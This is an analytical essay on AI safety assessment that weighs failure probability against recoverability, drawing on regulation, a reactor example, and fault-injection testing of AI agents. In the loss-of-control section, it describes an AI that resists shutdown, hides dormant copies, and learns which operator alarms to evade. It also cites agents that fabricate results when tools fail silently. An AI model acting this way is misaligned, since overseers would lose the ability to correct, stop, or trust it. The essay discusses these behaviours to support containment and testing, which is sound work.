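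After these concessions, the remaining disagreement is fairly small. Park and colleagues themselves describe resilience analysis as complementary to risk analysis. Aven and Thekdi treat risk as a combination of which events occur and what follows from them, and regard the second part as resilience. *On Some Foundational Issues Concerning the Relationship Between Risk and Resilience* (Aven, 2021) defends this view against a "resilience school" that leaves recovery out of its definition of risk. Aven seems to be right about ordinary usage. Most people would say a power cut is a greater risk to a hospital without a generator, even though the cut is no more likely there.

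### Leveson's reply to Hollnagel

Hollnagel has a more ambitious proposal, Safety-II. It defines safety as having as many things as possible go right, whereas Safety-I, which he regards as the usual approach, defines it as having as few things as possible go wrong. Under Safety-II, organisations learn by studying how people adjust their work to make it succeed. At the reactor, someone would investigate the batch that overheated and also watch how the operators get through hundreds of ordinary ones.

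Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, calls Hollnagel's Safety-I a straw man because she thinks almost nobody in the profession holds the view he attributes to it. In 40 years, she has never met an engineer who believed that designers can foresee and prevent everything. She also doubts that people can learn much about safety from uneventful work, because an operator can repeat a dangerous action for years without harm until the other conditions for an accident are present.

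The more important dispute is about where resilience comes from. *Safe by design?* (2020), a blog post comparing the two camps, explains that Leveson sees reliance on human adaptation as a sign that designers have failed to control hazards. Resilience engineers see it as inevitable because complex systems are messy. They add that people's adaptations usually make a system safer, but investigators tend to notice only those that contributed to an accident.

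Leveson argues that skilled people can recover from a failure only if the design allows it. They must be able to see the hazardous state in time to prevent the loss, get accurate information about what the system is doing, and have an effective way to act, such as the "undo" button in ordinary software. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded the basement that held the electrical supply the operators needed. Leveson describes the operators as potentially resilient but says the design left them no effective way to act.

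Another of her examples applies closely to AI controllers. Autopilots have sometimes compensated for a failing engine so well that the pilots learned of the problem only when the autopilot could no longer compensate, and they then had too little time to diagnose it. The reactor's controller could similarly hide a slowly blocking coolant pipe by opening the valve a little further every few minutes. The temperature would stay normal until the valve was fully open, and the operators would then take over a reactor that was about to overheat, with no extra cooling available.

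These arguments are strong objections to a safety case that relies on the experience of the control-room staff and includes little about what they can see and do. They are much weaker objections to recoverability as a criterion, which covers the equipment and the people together. Leveson's three conditions are a good place to start assessing recoverability. Resilience engineers can also reply that designers cannot provide for everything either, and Leveson accepts this. She thinks resilience will always be limited, and she wants people to remember that when they decide whether to build extremely dangerous systems and how much autonomy to allow them.

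In *Safety-III*, a later paper on healthcare, Leveson (2026) says designers should first try to eliminate a hazard, then to make it rarer, and only then to reduce its impact. For example, a nurse might connect a feeding tube to a line meant for medication. Connectors that do not fit together eliminate the hazard, and better procedures make it rarer. A way to notice and reverse the mistake before it harms the patient comes last, although Leveson thinks the safest solution is usually to have both prevention and a means of recovery. At the reactor, the equivalent of those connectors would be pipework that guarantees a minimum flow of coolant. If the owner could fit it cheaply, an excellent record of correcting low flow would be a poor reason not to.

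### Who bears the first harm

A promise to recover quickly can become an excuse for not preventing failures. A company might release an unreliable product, let customers discover the faults and describe the repairs as resilience. Short points out that Wildavsky's theory assumes companies' short-term interests are compatible with the kind of trial and error that improves safety, an assumption that has "not often stood up to empirical inquiry".

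The promised recovery may also be underfunded. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI developers gain from moving fast, while the benefits of being able to absorb a shock are spread across society, so developers have too little reason to pay for that ability. An assessor should therefore give no credit for a fallback that exists only in a plan.

Even a fast and well-funded recovery can leave somebody hurt. Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and, as he acknowledged, paid little attention to how they are distributed. His "rule of sacrifice" holds that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks, some of which go badly. If the reactor's owner tries the controller at one plant and learns from an overheating there, the company's other plants become safer, but the people living near the first plant bear the harm. Short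 thinks we should ask "How fair is safe enough?" instead of "How safe is safe enough?"

Katzman proposes spreading the losses. He writes that the least acceptable technologies benefit many people but concentrate the losses on a few victims, so compensation can make a technology more acceptable. He is surprised that Wildavsky criticised American injury law, which provides some such compensation. Money is a poorer remedy for lost health than for property damage, such as a broken roof.

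Event-based assessment has much the same weakness. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, observes that risk regulation usually assumes that people will use a technology despite its harms, works best for harms that are easy to quantify and typically does not make injured people whole. An expected loss is also a total, so it is the same whether the harm falls on shareholders or on neighbours. Fairness therefore favours neither criterion, but it is a reason for the safety case to state who would suffer before recovery takes effect, whether they agreed to it and who would compensate them. An assessor can also limit how often the system may fail, however well the plant recovers, which makes it harder for the owner to excuse failures by pointing to recovery.

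### A formula that joins the two criteria

Both criteria fit into one calculation:

expected harm = failure frequency × probability of non-recovery × severity

An event-based assessment provides the frequency and severity of failures. A recoverability assessment tries to measure the probability of non-recovery, which is the proportion of failures that nobody detects and corrects within the time budget.

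For the reactor, 1,000 faultless batches support an upper bound of 1.5 wrong settings a year, and the owner accepts at most 0.01 damaging overheatings a year. This limit counts every damaging overheating equally, so severity does not affect the calculation. To stay within the limit, the plant can fail to recover from at most 1 in 150 wrong settings (0.01 ÷ 1.5). If it can correct at least 149 of every 150 within 12 minutes, the owner does not need 300 years of trials.

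The formula can also reverse a choice between two systems. Suppose system A fails once in 10,000 runs, and its operators recover from 10% of the failures. System B fails once in 1,000 runs, but its operators recover from 99.9% of them. Over a million runs, A averages 100 failures, 90 of them unrecovered, while B averages 1,000 failures, one of them unrecovered.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
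| Failures | 100 | 1,000 |
| Recovered | 10 | 999 |
| Unrecovered | 90 | 1 |

If unrecovered failures are equally severe in both systems and recovered ones do no harm, A does 90 times as much harm as B, even though B fails ten times as often. An assessor who compared only failure rates would choose A, the more harmful system.

Now suppose the harm is immediate. All 100 of A's failures and all 1,000 of B's cause harm, so A is ten times better. B's operators may still restore the service every time, but only after the harm has occurred.

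Most real cases lie in between, because a recovered failure does some harm before anyone corrects it. Let h be that harm as a fraction of the harm from an unrecovered failure. Over a million runs, A does 90 + 10h units of harm and B does 1 + 999h. The two are equal when h is about 0.09, so B is the better choice only if recovery prevents more than about 91% of the harm. Including h also counts the harm to the first victims, which the assessment would otherwise treat as zero.

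Evidence is easier to obtain for B. If recovered failures do no harm, B remains better than A as long as its operators recover from more than 91% of failures. By the 95% convention used earlier, 32 successful drills in a row would support that figure, if the drills resembled real failures. Supporting A's failure rate would take about 30,000 faultless runs. Supporting a 99.9% recovery rate would take about 3,000 successful drills, but B needs a much lower rate than that to beat A.

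Multiplying these two averages understates the expected harm if recovery is less likely when failures are more common. This can happen because failures often come in clusters, and operators who reliably deal with one at a time may be unable to deal with six at once. A fault that makes failures more frequent may also disable the alarm. The assessor can reduce the error by doing the calculation separately for normal days and bad days, then weighting each result by how often such days occur.

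### A screening test

Recovery reduces harm only if it happens before most of the harm is done and works for most of the failures. An assessor can often tell from the system's design, before running any drills, that recovery won't meet these conditions. Recovery cannot be the main criterion if the harm is irreversible, happens faster than any response, goes undetected or occurs in many places at once.

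Irreversible harm is the most obvious case. If an AI system publishes a hospital's patient records, staff can take the page down within minutes, but they cannot retrieve the copies that strangers have made, so restoring the service does not undo the harm to patients. The EU's AI Act also treats reversibility as relevant to how risky a system is. The test depends on when the irreversible harm begins. A burst reactor vessel is irreversible too, but the wrong cooling setting that leads to it remains correctable for 12 minutes, so the reactor passes this part of the test.

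The reactor would fail on speed if a new recipe reduced those 12 minutes to 30 seconds. No amount of training would enable an operator to detect the error, decide what to do and restore the cooling in that time. An automatic valve might be fast enough, but if it weren't, the owner would have to rely on prevention.

Undetected failures are harder to screen for, because a recovery record includes only the failures that somebody noticed. Silent degradation is the typical example, as when a lender's model gradually misprices loans and nobody realises until borrowers default. The assessor should ask which measurement, independent of the AI system, would reveal a wrong answer, and how soon. A system fails this test if its own output is the only evidence that it is working.

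The fourth condition depends on how widely an organisation uses the system. Suppose 50 plants run the same controller, and one specialist team can help three plants at a time. The team may have handled every failure so far because the failures happened one at a time. If a faulty update then affects every plant on the same night, and the plants cannot recover without help, 47 of the 50 will suffer damage and the recovery rate will fall from 100% to 6%. Wildavsky warned about this kind of overload, which is especially relevant to AI because identical copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.

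An assessor should apply the test to each hazard separately. A hospital's AI system might schedule appointments, where mistakes are easy to undo, and set drug doses, where some are hard to undo. Good recovery from scheduling errors should not count as evidence that the system is safe to set doses. The assessor therefore needs a list of hazards even when recovery is the main criterion, though not necessarily a probability for each one.

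A system that fails the test may still be fit to deploy. Its owner can look for stronger evidence that failures are rare or change the design to make recovery possible, which is often easier. For example, a delay before publication gives a person time to stop the release of patient records, a separate sensor exposes errors that the controller would mask, and updating one plant at a time keeps a bad update from affecting all 50. Passing the test shows only that recovery could work, so the assessor still has to find out whether it does.

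### Loss of control over AI

Loss of control is the extreme case for any criterion based on recovery. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Plans for responding make sense only if control can be regained, so people have to act before any loss of control that would be irreversible.

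Gruetzemacher divides the response to an AI incident into two steps. Containment stops the incident by cutting off what the AI depends on, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Threat neutralisation then removes the danger before anyone switches these back on, because otherwise the AI might restart from dormant copies hidden on other devices. Society must then recover from both the incident and the containment, which in the worst cases could itself be a catastrophe. For example, a prolonged power cut would affect supply chains and life-support equipment.

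The right kind of containment depends on the cause. An accidental loss of control might happen when several AI systems interact too quickly for people to oversee them. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for this, which are automatic cut-offs that people prepare in advance and can quickly reset, like stock market trading halts. If an AI deliberately resists control, people need measures they can escalate in steps, from closer monitoring and isolation up to shutting down critical infrastructure. Circuit breakers are close to ordinary engineering, and the screening test suits them well.

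A deliberate loss of control could fail all four parts of the test. Its effects might be permanent. Some kinds of incident might move faster than people can make decisions, and be very hard to detect in time. Copies of the AI might be running in many countries. Such a loss of control would also break the formula's assumption that assessors can measure the probability of non-recovery in drills and then rely on it. Unlike a chemical reactor, an AI trying to avoid shutdown might work out which alarms its operators trust, so success in past drills would be weak evidence about the next incident.

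Preparation could still help. Gruetzemacher wants governments and companies to build safeguards that a highly capable AI could not bypass through persuasion or hacking, such as physical shutdown controls for energy infrastructure and hardware that will not run autonomous machines without cryptographic authorisation. These safeguards are meant to make regaining control possible, though extremely damaging, where it would otherwise be impossible. He also recommends protecting supplies of food, medicine and power, so that an emergency shutdown would do less damage and leaders would be more willing to order one.

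These measures look worthwhile as preparation for a disaster, but they give an assessor very little reason to approve a system that might cause one, because "extremely costly" falls far short of the return to an acceptable state that recoverability requires. Mengesha criticises AI developers' safety policies for neglecting what happens when prevention fails, and notes that even 99% reliable prevention is unlikely to contain everything. But he accepts that prevention dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* uses AI as an example of a threat for which reducing the probability may be more effective than increasing resilience.

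### Robust decision making

When experts disagree about both the failure rate and the recovery rate, and the assessor cannot settle on either, Mengesha recommends a third approach, robust decision making. The assessor tests each option against hundreds of plausible futures to find out where it fails and which options do acceptably in most of them. The usual procedure is to predict what will happen and then choose the best action, but when the prediction is very uncertain, people may argue endlessly over the assumptions or agree on a plan that fails if the future turns out differently.

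A small version with four futures shows how this works. It adds a third system, C, which fails once in 5,000 runs and whose operators recover from 99% of failures. The table gives the number of harmful failures in a million runs. In every row except the last, recovered failures count as harmless.

| Future | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery works as measured | 90 | 1 | 2 |
| Staff cuts reduce recovery to 95% for B and C | 90 | 50 | 10 |
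| A shared sensor fault reduces it to 50% for B and C | 90 | 500 | 100 |
| Harm is immediate | 100 | 1,000 | 200 |

B is the best choice if recovery works as measured, but it does ten times as much harm as A if harm is immediate. A is the best choice in the last two futures but does 90 times as much harm as B in the first. C is best only in the second future, but it never does more than twice the harm of the best system. An assessor who could not tell which future to expect might reasonably choose C, or choose B and pay to make the shared sensor fault impossible.

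Mengesha would apply the same thinking between organisations. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans in advance for what they would do in each of a set of scenarios, and a public authority would look for gaps and conflicts. Comparing the plans can reveal that two organisations each expect the other to act first, even if they disagree about how likely a crisis is.

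Robust decision making is limited by the futures people choose to consider. A future that nobody imagined will be missing from the table, just as an unforeseen event is missing from a list of hazards. The result also depends on which futures count as plausible. If engineers can show that harm is never immediate and that no sensor fault can disable both the controller and its alarm, the last two rows can be removed, leaving a choice between B and C. B then has one fewer failure per million runs than C if recovery works as measured, but 40 more if the owner cuts staff, so the assessor would want to know how likely those cuts are.

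## Setting limits on how long and how badly a service may fail

An assessor can judge recovery only against a deadline. At the reactor, chemistry determines the deadline, because damage begins 12 minutes after the cooling goes wrong. Most services have no such obvious deadline. If a bank's payment system stops for ten minutes, some customers will be annoyed, but if it stops for a fortnight, some will be unable to pay the rent. Somebody has to decide in advance how long or how badly the service can be disrupted before the disruption becomes intolerable. This limit is called an impact tolerance. British financial regulators have required firms to set impact tolerances since March 2022, so the finance industry has several years of experience with using a recovery limit in place of a probability target.

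### The British rules

Two regulators share the work. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looks after customers and markets, and its binding rules are in *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*. Under both regimes, a firm works through the same four steps.

A firm begins by identifying its important business services. These deliver something specific to identifiable people outside the firm, and their disruption could seriously harm customers, the firm or the financial system. Cash withdrawals would probably qualify at a high-street bank. Payroll would not, because its users are inside the firm. The bank must still consider payroll if an important service depends on it. The FCA tells firms to treat each service separately, which makes sense because customers can wait much longer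 for a mortgage decision than for cash.

The firm then sets an impact tolerance for each service. One method the PRA suggests is to imagine an outage of a certain length, judge the consequences, and keep lengthening it until it would endanger the firm, its policyholders or financial stability. The tolerance must include a length of time and must hold at the busiest times of the year. A firm can add other measures, such as the value of payments it fails to process or the percentage of normal capacity it must keep running.

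The PRA gives the example of a firm that looks after securities for fund managers. After six hours of disruption, its customers may be unable to settle their trades, which concerns the FCA. After eight hours, damage to its reputation threatens the firm's survival, which concerns the PRA. The firm can satisfy both regulators by preparing to meet the six-hour limit.

Firms must ignore the cause and probability of a disruption when they set limits on how long and how badly a service may fail. A six-hour limit, for example, applies whether the cause is a flood, a botched software update or an unresponsive AI model. In an event-based assessment, firms must identify a cause before they can estimate anything.

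In the third step, mapping, the firm documents the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each service needs, including those that belong to suppliers. Without a map, a firm may not realise that two of its services rely on the same supplier, or that only one employee knows how to restart them.

Finally, the firm tests whether it could stay within each limit in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The FCA's list of scenarios includes corrupted data, the absence of key people and the loss of an outside supplier. The PRA accepts that no firm can withstand everything, and that some might not withstand the loss of power or telecommunications. It still wants firms to test scenarios in which they expect to exceed the limit, so that the board can decide whether exceeding it is acceptable.

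This last step does involve probability. The PRA does not want firms to spend much time on the relative probability of incidents, but calling a scenario implausible is a judgement about probability, even if a rough one. The regulators use probability to choose tests but not to set limits. This seems about right, because people can often agree that six hours without a service would be intolerable even when they have no idea how likely that is.

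Each limit applies to a single disruption and does not restrict how often disruptions happen. A firm with a six-hour tolerance could fail for five hours every week, or 260 hours a year, without exceeding it. Such a firm would probably break other financial rules, but an assessor who borrows the idea for an AI system should also limit how often the system may fail. The reactor's owner limits both duration and frequency, allowing at most 12 minutes for any one wrong setting and one damaging overheating in 100 years.

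### What supervisors found in 2026

Firms had until the end of March 2025 to show that they could stay within their limits. Each firm records its evidence in a self-assessment, which its board must approve. In *Operational resilience* (2026), the FCA reviewed these documents a year later and found good progress overall. It treated the 2025 outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare as plausible scenarios that firms should test, and acknowledged that many would struggle to stay within their limits if a major supplier failed.

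The law firm Covington (2026) summarises the weaknesses the FCA found. Some firms had mapped mostly their IT, and gaps in the mapping of suppliers made vulnerabilities harder to find. Some had not tested their communication plans. Others declared that there was no scenario from which they could not recover, without evidence that they had tested this properly, and the FCA questioned how their boards had felt able to approve the statement. A firm that has never found a scenario it cannot recover from has probably not searched hard enough, and the same is probably true of an AI system's operator who reports a perfect recovery record.

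In May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement about frontier AI (the most capable models). They warned that these models can already hack better, faster and more cheaply than a skilled practitioner. They told firms to fix vulnerabilities faster, manage the risks from suppliers and open-source software, and be able to recover quickly, but presented this as a reminder of existing expectations. The statement is about attackers using AI against banks and hardly covers failures of a bank's own AI.

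New reporting rules may help with that. From 18 March 2027, according to Mondaq, the regulators' definition of an incident will cover damage to the integrity of customers' data as well as interruptions to a service. But firms will not have to report near misses, so assessors will learn little from the reports about how often firms catch an error before it does harm, which they need to know to estimate a recovery rate.

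### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, focuses on information and communication technology, including AI. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, a firm must document the functions that rely on technology, detect anomalies promptly and have a policy for keeping the business going, and its managers are responsible for these arrangements.

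DORA emphasizes quality more than the British rules do. Its definition of digital operational resilience covers both the quality and the continued provision of financial services. It also directed EU financial supervisors to write standards under which firms test their continuity plans against scenarios in which the quality of a critical function "deteriorates to an unacceptable level or fails". A bank that tests only for a complete outage therefore meets only part of the requirement.

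The European Union requires firms to classify incidents by the number of clients affected, duration, geographical spread, data lost, importance of the service and cost. An assessor could use the same list before an incident occurs to choose measures for an impact tolerance.

The technical standards that accompany DORA still require firms to measure both the impact and the likelihood of threats and vulnerabilities. European banks therefore have to assess both specific events and their own resilience. The likelihoods help a bank decide which weakness to fix first, and the continuity tests show what will happen if it chose wrongly.

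### Trustworthy systems that nobody can replace

Most AI-specific rules, including the EU AI Act, focus on whether a system is accurate, fair, transparent and well supervised. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Oxford computer scientist Jonathan Shelby (2026) argues that a system can have all these qualities and still be a serious liability. A bank might build an essential service around an excellent model from one outside company and never rehearse how it would carry on if that company changed the model or went offline. Shelby blames this partly on how firms are organised. One team checks models for accuracy and fairness, another plans for disruptions, and the two rarely share a list of the AI systems the firm depends on.

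Shelby's remedy is to classify every AI component by criticality and substitutability. Criticality is how much an important service would suffer if the component failed. Substitutability is how easily the firm could deliver the service without it, and has three grades. A component is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort and in an acceptable time. It is degradable if the firm could fall back on something more basic, such as a manual process or a fixed set of rules, within the impact tolerance. It is irreducible if there is no workable alternative.

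| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, plan an exit, and try to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Monitor it, and make sure it does not creep into critical services |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

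A firm can use the matrix to decide where to spend its effort without estimating failure probabilities. Shelby acknowledges that the grades are qualitative and proposes a numerical score for substitutability as future work. Until one exists, an assessor can improve the matrix by checking every alternative against the impact tolerance. For example, switching providers in three weeks may be an acceptable effort, but it is too slow for a service that can be down for only six hours.

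Shelby applies the matrix to three invented but typical cases. In the first, a firm uses a chatbot to answer customers' initial queries and has a contact centre with enough staff to take over. The chatbot is important but degradable, which puts it in Tier 2. The danger is that the firm gradually cuts the contact centre because the chatbot works so well.

For example, suppose customers send 10,000 queries a day and the firm's impact tolerance requires it to answer at least half of them during a disruption. A contact centre with staff for 6,000 queries a day can meet that limit as a fallback. After two rounds of cuts, it has staff for only 3,000. The plan still names the contact centre as the fallback and the telephone numbers still work, but the firm would miss its limit on the first day of a disruption.

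Shelby's rule is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". People need to be on duty, still know how to do the work without the AI, and practise often enough to stay capable. Otherwise he calls the fallback fictional and treats the component as irreducible, which moves the chatbot from Tier 2 to Tier 1. This is stricter than giving an understaffed fallback partial credit, and perhaps too strict where a service can usefully run at 30% of capacity. It is still the right default for an assessor, because the people who wrote the plan have an incentive to be optimistic about it.

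### When the service is up but the answers are wrong

In Shelby's second case, a firm starts screening its payments for suspicious activity with a machine-learning model and scraps the fixed rules it used before. Nothing can take over if the model fails, so it belongs in Tier 1. The model could also gradually let more suspicious payments through, or block more legitimate ones, while still responding to every request on time.

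This is silent degradation, and a limit on downtime cannot detect it. Shelby describes a lender whose credit model scores every application promptly as the firm moves into a new group of customers. The model has less information about these customers, so its decisions get steadily worse while every measure of availability stays healthy. If the lender's impact tolerance is four hours of downtime, it could misjudge applicants for a year without recording a breach.

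Shelby attributes this to resilience rules that regulators designed for outages. That is a little unfair, because the PRA already regards a service that continues with "insufficient integrity" as outside its impact tolerance, and DORA's continuity tests cover deteriorating quality. The larger problem is that a firm has to decide for itself what counts as a wrong answer and then look for wrong answers, whereas it can read its downtime off a dashboard.

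To add a limit on correctness, the firm needs an error rate it cannot tolerate, a maximum time at that rate, a way to measure the rate and an action to take when the measured rate is too high. Suppose the payment model normally misclassifies 2% of payments, and the firm decides that 6% would be intolerable for more than three days. Every day, staff give the model 200 new test payments whose correct classification they know. The model will get about 4 of them wrong at its normal error rate and about 12 wrong at the 6% limit. The firm decides to switch to its fallback whenever the model gets 10 or more wrong.

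If the test payments resemble real ones, a healthy model will trigger a needless switch about once in 130 days. A model with a 6% error rate has a 77% chance of triggering the switch on the first day and about a 95% chance within two days. That leaves a day to bring in the fallback, if the firm still has one. Raising the threshold to 12 would cause fewer false alarms but miss a 6% error rate on almost half of all days.

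The test payments need to resemble real ones. A test set drawn from last year's fraud will not show that the model misses a new kind of fraud, just as Shelby's lender could not have learned about its new customers from old loan applications. He therefore recommends also monitoring the inputs for changes. A change in the inputs doesn't prove that the answers are wrong, but it is a sign that the test set may be out of date. All of this is harder when the firm rents the model from an outside provider, because the provider may change the version without notice.

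A limit on correctness has the same gap as a limit on downtime. Suppose the firm screens 10,000 payments a day. Three days at 6%, the worst episode it tolerates, would add 1,200 errors to the usual number. A year at 3%, which never breaches the limit, would add 36,500, about 30 times as many. The firm probably needs an annual limit on errors as well. It probably also needs separate limits for missed fraud and wrongly blocked payments, because a single error rate could stay the same while one got much worse and the other improved.

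A service that crosses the limit should sometimes be switched off. The PRA notes that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it when a firm cannot vouch for its data. The FCA would usually let a firm resume a degraded service only if doing so was more beneficial than waiting for a full repair. For an AI system, the assessor can ask who has the authority to stop a service that appears to be working, and whether that person would be willing to use it.

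A disruption to an AI service ends when the firm has good reason to trust the system's answers again, which may be hours after the system restarts. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, the analyst Johnny Yu recommends checking an AI system's outputs after a recovery, because the same input does not always produce the same output. If an attacker has corrupted the data, the latest backup may be corrupted too.

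### Can one AI provider replace another?

Shelby's third case is a firm that uses one AI provider's model for its chatbot, several internal tools and the analysis of new customers' documents. Perhaps none of these uses is critical on its own, but a failure at the provider would disrupt them all at once. He recommends assessing the provider as a whole and writing software that lets the firm switch to another provider's model.

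For this reason, regulators have begun to supervise some suppliers directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list of critical providers under DORA. According to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, the list has 19 providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Britain has a similar scheme, and Shelby reports that commentators expect major AI and cloud companies to come under it.

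A backup provider helps only if it does not fail at the same time as the main one. On 3 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude, SpaceXAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT all had problems on the same morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but all three going down at once is unusual. The times below are in Pacific Time and come from the companies' statements, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

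| Company | Start | End | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| SpaceXAI | About 6:30 | 10:05 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| OpenAI | 7:43 | 8:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

All three companies had service problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes, from 7:43 to 8:17. Many requests still got through, since the companies mostly reported higher error rates rather than a total loss of service. But a firm that relied on one of them, with the other two as backups, could not have counted on a working model during that time. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several providers, also had problems that morning and blamed them on Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*.

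Nobody has confirmed a common cause. SpaceXAI, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic, apologised to unnamed "compute partners" affected by the Memphis outage. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not said whether the two problems were related. The big cloud companies reported no downtime. Some users suggested that people who lost Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it, but OpenAI gave a different explanation.

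The 34-minute overlap could have been a coincidence, depending on how often each provider has problems. Suppose each has problems 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If those problems were independent, all three providers would be in trouble together for 0.005 × 0.005 × 0.005 of the time, or about 4 seconds a year, and 34 minutes would be roughly 500 years' worth of overlap. At 2%, the expected overlap rises to about 4 minutes a year, so 34 minutes is only about eight years' worth and coincidence is quite plausible. One morning cannot settle the question, but it does show why an assessor should not simply multiply the providers' failure rates, especially when one company rents its computers from another or when a failed provider's customers all plan to use the same backup.

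How much this matters depends on the impact tolerance. A firm that used only Claude and could tolerate six hours of disruption did not need a second provider, because the problem ended in under three hours. A firm with a 30-minute limit could have exceeded it even if it used all three providers. Google's Gemini had only minor problems that day, so adding it as a fourth provider might have helped, but a manual process or a simple set of rules would not have depended on any of these companies.

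Switching also takes preparation. Yu says, as far as he knows, a firm cannot simply transfer login credentials or conversation state from one provider's model to another's. The replacement may also make different mistakes, so the firm has to run its correctness tests on that model before an emergency. A contract with a second provider therefore counts as a fallback only if the firm has tried the switch and timed it.

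### The reactor's nine minutes

The reactor's 12 minutes apply to any wrong cooling setting, whatever caused it, just as a bank's impact tolerance applies to any disruption. To check whether recovery fits, the assessor adds up everything that has to happen between the wrong setting and a safe temperature. Suppose the alarm sounds 2 minutes after the setting goes wrong, the operator takes 4 minutes to diagnose the problem and correct the setting, and the extra cooling needs 3 minutes to take effect:

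2 + 4 + 3 = 9 minutes

The recovery takes 9 of the 12 minutes, leaving 3 to spare. If the plant recorded only the operator's response time, it would report 4 minutes and appear to have three times as much time as it needs.

Three minutes is a small margin. If every step took a third longer, the plant would use all 12 minutes. An operator who was busy elsewhere and needed more than 3 minutes to reach the controls would arrive too late, however skilled. On a night shift with nobody on duty, the 4 minutes in the middle of the sum would be unrealistic, as with Shelby's unstaffed contact centre.

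The alarm must sound within 5 minutes of the error, because the operator and the cooling need the other 7. A setting slightly too low might not raise the temperature that quickly, and the plant would then have the same problem as a bank that monitors only downtime. The owner could add a limit on correctness by having a separate instrument compare the coolant flow with what the recipe needs and sound the alarm if the two differ by more than a set amount. That alarm could sound before the reactor warms up, but the instrument would need the correct figure for the recipe.

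A typical recovery takes 9 minutes, but whether the plant meets the owner's limit depends on the slow recoveries, because it has to correct at least 149 of every 150 wrong settings in time. If the alarm always takes 2 minutes and the cooling always takes 3, the operator has 7 minutes. An operator who takes longer than that 1 time in 100 will miss the target, even with an average of 4 minutes.

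## Testing whether the system can detect, contain and undo a failure

The reactor's controller made no mistakes in its 1,000 trial batches, so the plant has no record of correcting one. The assessor has to cause wrong settings on purpose to test whether the plant would correct at least 149 of every 150 within 12 minutes. The same kind of test works for an AI agent that uses software tools, although deleting a file or sending a payment is often harder to reverse than changing a valve setting.

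### Running a fault-injection test

The assessor first chooses which faults to test. The hazard list from an event-based assessment is a good source, but each hazard usually needs several faults, because the same wrong reactor setting can arise in ways that are easy or hard to notice.

| Fault | How the tester injects it | What the drill tests |
|---|---|---|
| Far too little cooling | Override the controller's output | The temperature alarm and the operator |
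| Cooling 5% too low | Override the output slightly | Whether anyone notices a plausible error |
| Controller stops responding | Halt its software | Whether the plant falls back to a safe setting |
| Cooling valve sticks | Hold the valve in place | Whether there is another way to cool the reactor |
| Temperature sensor freezes | Replace its signal with a constant, normal reading | Whether anything else can detect overheating |

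Faults also differ in how long they last. Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, placed software between AI agents and their tools to make the tools fail permanently, briefly or intermittently. An agent can often get past a brief fault by trying again, but a permanent one calls for a different way of doing the job. Tests should also include silent faults. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) gives the example of a tool that returns a truncated result without an error message, so the agent has no error to react to.

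The tester then injects each fault where a failed drill will do no damage. The plant could fill the reactor with water and use a heater to imitate the heat of the reaction. The point of injection also affects what the drill tests. Overriding the controller's output tests everything that happens after a wrong setting, but not the sensors that might have caused it.

Timing starts when the tester injects the fault. The tester records when someone or something detects the fault, when the danger stops growing, when the process is back in an acceptable state, and when somebody has confirmed this. The tester times containment separately because it can extend the deadline. For example, if an operator stops the flow of ingredients 4 minutes after the error and this halves the rate of heating, the remaining 8 minutes become 16.

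The last step is to check the restored state using evidence from outside the system under test. Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, tested AI agents on an isolated copy of GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track problems. One injected fault was a forged confirmation that a check had passed when no check had run. Gupta could catch this by inspecting the files and records directly. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, kept a separate record of every change an agent's actions actually made and compared it with the agent software's own log.

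At the reactor, the assessor would need a second thermometer and probably a sample of the mixture. A normal temperature is not enough to confirm recovery, because an operator who overcorrected may have let unreacted ingredients build up.

Some runs should contain no fault, so that testers can measure how often the safeguards interrupt normal work. More than half of Xu's 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems contained no fault.

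### The resilience curve

A drill produces a record of performance over time. Michel Bruneau and colleagues (2003), in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*, proposed a way to summarise such a record after an earthquake, and engineers now use it for many other systems. Let Q(t) be performance at time t, as a percentage of normal. The curve drops when something fails and climbs as the system recovers. The loss is the area between normal performance and the curve:

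loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt

from the start of the failure to full recovery.

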